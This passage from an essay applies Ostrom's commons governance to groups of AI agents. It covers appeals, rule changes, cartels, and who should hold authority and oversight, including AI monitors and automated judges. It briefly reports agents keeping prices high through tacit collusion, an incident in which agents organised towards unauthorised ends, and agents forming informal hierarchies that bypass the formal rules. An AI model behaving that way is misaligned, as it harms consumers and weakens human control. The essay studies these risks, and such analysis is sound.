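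**Appeals.** A pause takes effect immediately, because a faulty agent could use up its firm's calls before a hearing. A firm that appeals a fine doesn't have to pay until the appeal is over. Two people from firms with no stake in the dispute hear each appeal within two working days and give their reasons to all five members. They may use an AI system to search the logs, but it should run on a different model from the one that raised the alarm. If a pause was wrong, the firm gets extra calls from the reserve the next day, although these may not make up for a missed deadline.

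**Rule changes.** Firms and their agents may propose changes, and software runs each proposal on the past month's log to show who would have gained or lost. Each firm has one vote, which a person casts. Changing the size of the reserve or the rules for pausing agents takes three votes, and changing shares or membership takes four. New rules take effect after a week, but in an emergency three firms can adopt a limit that lasts one day.

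The lower threshold lets the firms correct small errors without requiring unanimity, a rule that slowed reform in some Swiss villages. The higher threshold makes it harder for three firms to take calls away from the other two. Neither protects the firms' customers, who depend on the agents' work but have no vote in the pool.

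## Who should hold authority over a group of AI agents?

The five firms' customers had no vote because the pool's rules counted only the firms as users. Ostrom's principles of collective choice and recognition give users the right to make their own rules, which assumes that everyone knows who the users are. Users were easy to identify in a fishing village because the people who caught the fish also went hungry if the fish ran out.

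*An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of Ostrom's 1990 book, explains that users look hard for better rules because their livelihoods depend on them. Village fishers also plan for the long term, while the operators of a large trawler can move along the coast once the fish are gone. An AI agent has no livelihood at stake, but its operator pays the bills and takes the profit, and other people may depend on its work. The right to make rules could therefore go to the agents, to their operators, or to everyone affected by the agents' actions.

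### Agents, operators or everyone affected

Agents are closest to the resource, and some agents in Rehm's simulated fishery wrote useful laws. But a short note in the prompt could change their votes, so if agents made the rules, whoever wrote their prompts would hold the real authority. This objection would be weaker if agents had stable interests of their own that they could defend against their operators.

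The group as a whole might be a better candidate to hold authority than its members. Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026) with the philosopher Christian List introduces his idea of "group agency", which treats firms and states as agents with goals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that liability law should treat a coordinated system of agents as one entity, much as it treats a company. That could help a victim who cannot tell which agent caused the harm, provided the entity has money to pay. But being liable would not give the group a claim to write its own rules, just as a company that is liable for its pollution does not set the legal limit.

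Operators are more like Ostrom's users, because they pay for the resource and lose income if it fails. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) finds the same relationship in the work of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a representative's agreements bind the person who authorised them. Törnberg also treats operators as accountable for what their agents do, and Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

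However, operators authorise only their own agents' bargains. Baronchelli points out that thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. People may not notice that these terms put them at a disadvantage. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, and in some runs employees were randomly assigned a stronger or weaker model. In two simulated runs, an agent using the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while one using the weaker model sold the same bicycle for $38. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as the others did. Someone's willingness to use an agent is therefore weak evidence that they accept the terms agents set with one another.

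The broadest option is to share authority among everyone the agents affect. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent works with representatives of the public, governments and companies to develop rules for groups of agents. The rules can cover which agents may join, how they must treat one another, what the penalties are and when agents may act in the real world. In one example, a group of agents processes applications for a government agency. The applicants do not operate the agents, but a wrong decision harms them most.

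Deciding who counts as affected by a group of AI agents is hard. A delivery company's agents affect its customers, its drivers and people who live on busy streets. If all of them had equal votes, thousands of people with a small interest could outvote a few hundred drivers whose jobs were at stake. But people can have a say without a vote, such as through a right to see the results or to complain. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to put it right.

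### A well-run cartel

The choice between operators and everyone affected matters most when users can profit at outsiders' expense. A cartel does this. Its member firms agree to sell less, or charge more, than they would if they competed. Suppose the lake's five users sell their fish in a town where the price per ton is

8,000 − 100 × C dollars,

where C is their total catch in tons. They could take 50 tons a round without shrinking the stock, but they agree to stop at 40.

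| Total catch | Lake at the start of the next round | Price per ton | Income of the five users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 100 tons | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| 40 tons | 100 tons | $4,000 | $160,000 |

The users gain $10,000 and the townspeople lose $45,000. The townspeople pay $1,000 more for each of the 40 tons they buy, and they go without another 10 tons that were worth a total of $5,000 more to them than the old price. The fish do not benefit, because the lake is full at the start of the next round either way.

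Like the herdsman, each member of the cartel is tempted to take more than its share. A user who lands nine tons instead of eight earns an extra $3,100, while the lower price costs the other four $3,200. To last, the cartel must control who belongs, check what each member sells and discourage cheating, as a fishery must. *On Corporate Cartels as Common Pool Resources* therefore treats a cartel's excess profit as a common-pool resource.

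Schmal (2024), in *Polycentric governance in collusive agreements*, looked for signs of self-government in data on 191 cartels from 2012 to 2018. Polycentric governance means governance by several partly independent centres of authority. The vitamin cartels of the 1990s were partly polycentric. Top managers made the agreements, and lower-level staff reviewed them in separate meetings. The Japanese firm Takeda refused to attend joint meetings about vitamin C and dealt only with the Swiss firm Roche.

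Schmal did not find that larger cartels fell apart sooner, even though each additional member could cheat or confess, and suggests that polycentric governance may help explain why. The evidence is weak because it consists of correlations among cartels that authorities had uncovered. Cartels also don't match Ostrom's list exactly. Earlier research he cites found that cartels were much more stable when they compensated members for unexpected swings in demand than when they punished members for breaking the agreement. The vitamin cartels did have the familiar trouble with boundaries, because their high prices attracted new competitors.

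AI agents may reach the same result without any agreement. Baronchelli cites simulated markets in which simple learning programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and a later study that found the same with language-model agents. In the market experiment described earlier, monitoring and escalating fines reduced collusion, but a cartel could use the same tools to enforce it.

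### What Ostrom's framework offers against cartels

Ostrom's chapter explicitly excludes cartels. She analysed resources from the users' perspective, and only considered users who had no market power and did not significantly affect the environment of people outside the group. Cartels therefore do not refute her findings, but they are a warning to anyone who applies her principles to companies' agents, since companies often have market power.

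Two of Ostrom's principles, recognition by government and nested layers of authority, can still help. A government can refuse recognition. Six truck makers, with about 90 per cent of Europe's market for medium and heavy trucks, colluded for at least 14 years, but they could not have asked a court to enforce their agreement. Competition authorities can also offer leniency to a member that confesses, which makes every other member less secure. With nested layers, a higher layer can represent the townspeople, whom the five fishers leave out.

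Ostrom's framework does not specify when a government should refuse recognition. One possible test is whether a looser limit would protect the resource equally well. When the lake is full, a limit of 50 tons protects it as well as a limit of 40, so the lower limit only raises the price. But if disease has cut the stock to 80 tons, 40 tons is exactly the sustainable yield. Whether the 40-ton limit is conservation or price-fixing therefore depends on the stock, and officials need independent figures for it because the fishers have a reason to understate it.

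### Who sets the purpose?

Törnberg distinguishes a group of agents' collective capability, or what it can accomplish, from its collective alignment, or whether it keeps to the purposes and limits people have set. A group can be highly capable but poorly aligned, as in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, when agents organised themselves towards unauthorised ends. He proposes seven principles for AI institutions.

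| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who benefit from a shared service also help to provide it |
| Accountable authority | Explicit rules assign authority, and others can challenge its decisions |
| Separate functions | Tasks that need different standards stay apart, such as judging whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves |
| Independent judgement | Agents pursue different approaches and assess the results separately |
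| Criticism and correction | Agents and people can challenge and revise earlier conclusions |
| Human direction | People set the purposes and acceptable risks, and agents choose the means |
| Adaptation | People watch how the rules work in practice and revise them |

Most of the list would help a cartel as much as a laboratory. The exception is human direction, which concerns the group's purpose. In science, Törnberg would have people choose research goals and allocate resources to them, while agents chose the hypotheses and methods. Rewards would depend on independently confirmed progress. He accepts that this could push agents towards easily measured results and away from unexpected discoveries.

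Törnberg also holds that the people in charge must answer to those affected. This rules out the simplest version of human control, in which agents obey an operator who answers to nobody. But he does not explain how affected people would hold anyone to account, and he concedes that experiments can test whether agents keep to an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate. His own journal for AI agents applies the first five principles in the table but not human direction or adaptation. It has a written constitution and a public log, but he designed it and runs it himself. Such control by one person is reasonable for an experimental journal but would not be for a market on which people's incomes depend.

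### How far each authority reaches

No matter who should hold authority over a group of agents, someone must be able to exercise it. Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What trust rests on | Who can act on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation governs all of them | The agents' common origin | The organisation |
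| Federation | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed on or a platform has set | The shared framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open environment | No central body | Verification, where it exists | Each organisation for its own agents, and beyond that only collective action |

An organisation can leave the first tier without noticing. For example, if a customer sends an AI agent to a company's help desk, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern.

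The five firms with the data service form a federation. Reid and colleagues suggest that a federation's framework should define acceptable conduct and name arbitrators for disputes. Such a framework protects the members from one another but does little for their customers. A cartel is also a federation, and Reid and colleagues' report lists collusion among the failures to expect at this tier. The report identifies who can act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open who should have the power to act.

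Agents in an open environment may have no authority to appeal to. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Next time, more captains will be tempted to ignore the warning. Bariach and Law compare this to Hobbes's "state of nature", in which no common power enforces reasonable norms.

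### One authority or several?

A single authority over AI agents, like the sovereign Hobbes wanted everyone to obey, would have two clear advantages. It could act quickly in a crisis such as the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Rival platforms might not have agreed on what was happening in that time. It could also detect patterns that span many groups. In an experiment by Baronchelli and his colleagues, language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. Populations could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference alone, so an inspector who tested each agent separately would have missed it.

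Baronchelli disagrees with Hobbes. He expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. Several centres of authority therefore also need a way to deal with one another, as the irrigators on Valencia's canals did through their shared court.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a mixture of markets and oversight. They use the term "sandbox economy" for markets where agents trade with one another, and expect one to develop by accident, with few barriers to stop a crash from spreading to everyone else. No single government or company can put up those barriers, because many people's choices create the connections through which a crash would spread. Creating a central authority would involve the same difficulty, since governments and companies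 would first have to agree to it.

In these markets, each person's agent would get the same budget of a special currency and bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, the result would pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues admit that stronger agents might still bid better, and that the auction would leave out people who have no agent unless another procedure were added for them.

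The proposal has three layers of oversight. AI monitors would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, automated judges could freeze an account or a transaction, and people would decide the hardest cases. To argue against full central control, it cites a traffic model in which a planner who directed most of the vehicles could not find a plan that both suited every driver and withstood competition. One traffic model is weak evidence about a whole economy, and the rest of the proposal is untested. The proposal recommends starting with small pilots, such as allocating water in a single farming district.

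None of these proposals would have one body decide everything. Some powers require information from beyond a single pool, such as the powers to detect collusion between platforms, trace an agent to its operator and stop a spreading crash. Five firms can divide 10,000 calls among themselves without that information because they know their own needs. If they divide the calls badly, the damage mostly stays within their pool, whereas a central allocator's mistake would affect every pool.

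### A constitution written by people

People and agents could divide authority using Ostrom's three levels of rules. People would keep the constitutional decisions, and agents would settle everyday allocation.

| Level | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | People from the firms and representatives of their customers, subject to a public authority's approval | What the pool is for, who belongs and who has a vote |
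| Collective choice | People from the firms, who may consider agents' proposals | Shares, the size of the reserve and penalties |
| Operational | Agents | Which tasks get today's calls |

People could not review 10,000 calls a day, so this arrangement saves their time for the decisions that matter most, such as a change in membership, which they can discuss for a week.

A constitution does not prevent a cartel. Suppose the lake's constitution limits the total catch to 50 tons, and the five users' agents learn to stop at 40 because a smaller catch raises the price. They have neither exceeded the limit nor changed a constitutional rule. The people in charge could require a catch of exactly 50 tons, but in a season when the stock is down to 80, that would leave only 30 tons, which would grow to 60. A fixed minimum, like a fixed maximum, does not adjust to the state of the lake. People would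 have to compare the catch with both the stock and the price, and be able to overrule the agents.

Everyday decisions can also become rules. Törnberg warns that agents may develop informal conventions and hierarchies that bypass the formal ones. If the agents always let one firm go first when several have urgent tasks, that firm has gained a privilege that nobody voted for. Several months of logs could reveal the habit, even though a single day's log would look normal. The firms could then openly adopt it or forbid it.

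The division also does not settle which people should write the constitution. If only the five firms wrote it, they could design the pool to keep prices high and instruct their agents to do the same. Customers' representatives could object, but the firms might outvote them, so the table gives a public authority the power to refuse approval. A customer who suspects price-fixing should be able to complain to a regulator who can demand all five firms' logs, compare them with the firms' prices and order a change. The pool's auditor can also see those logs but works for the firms.
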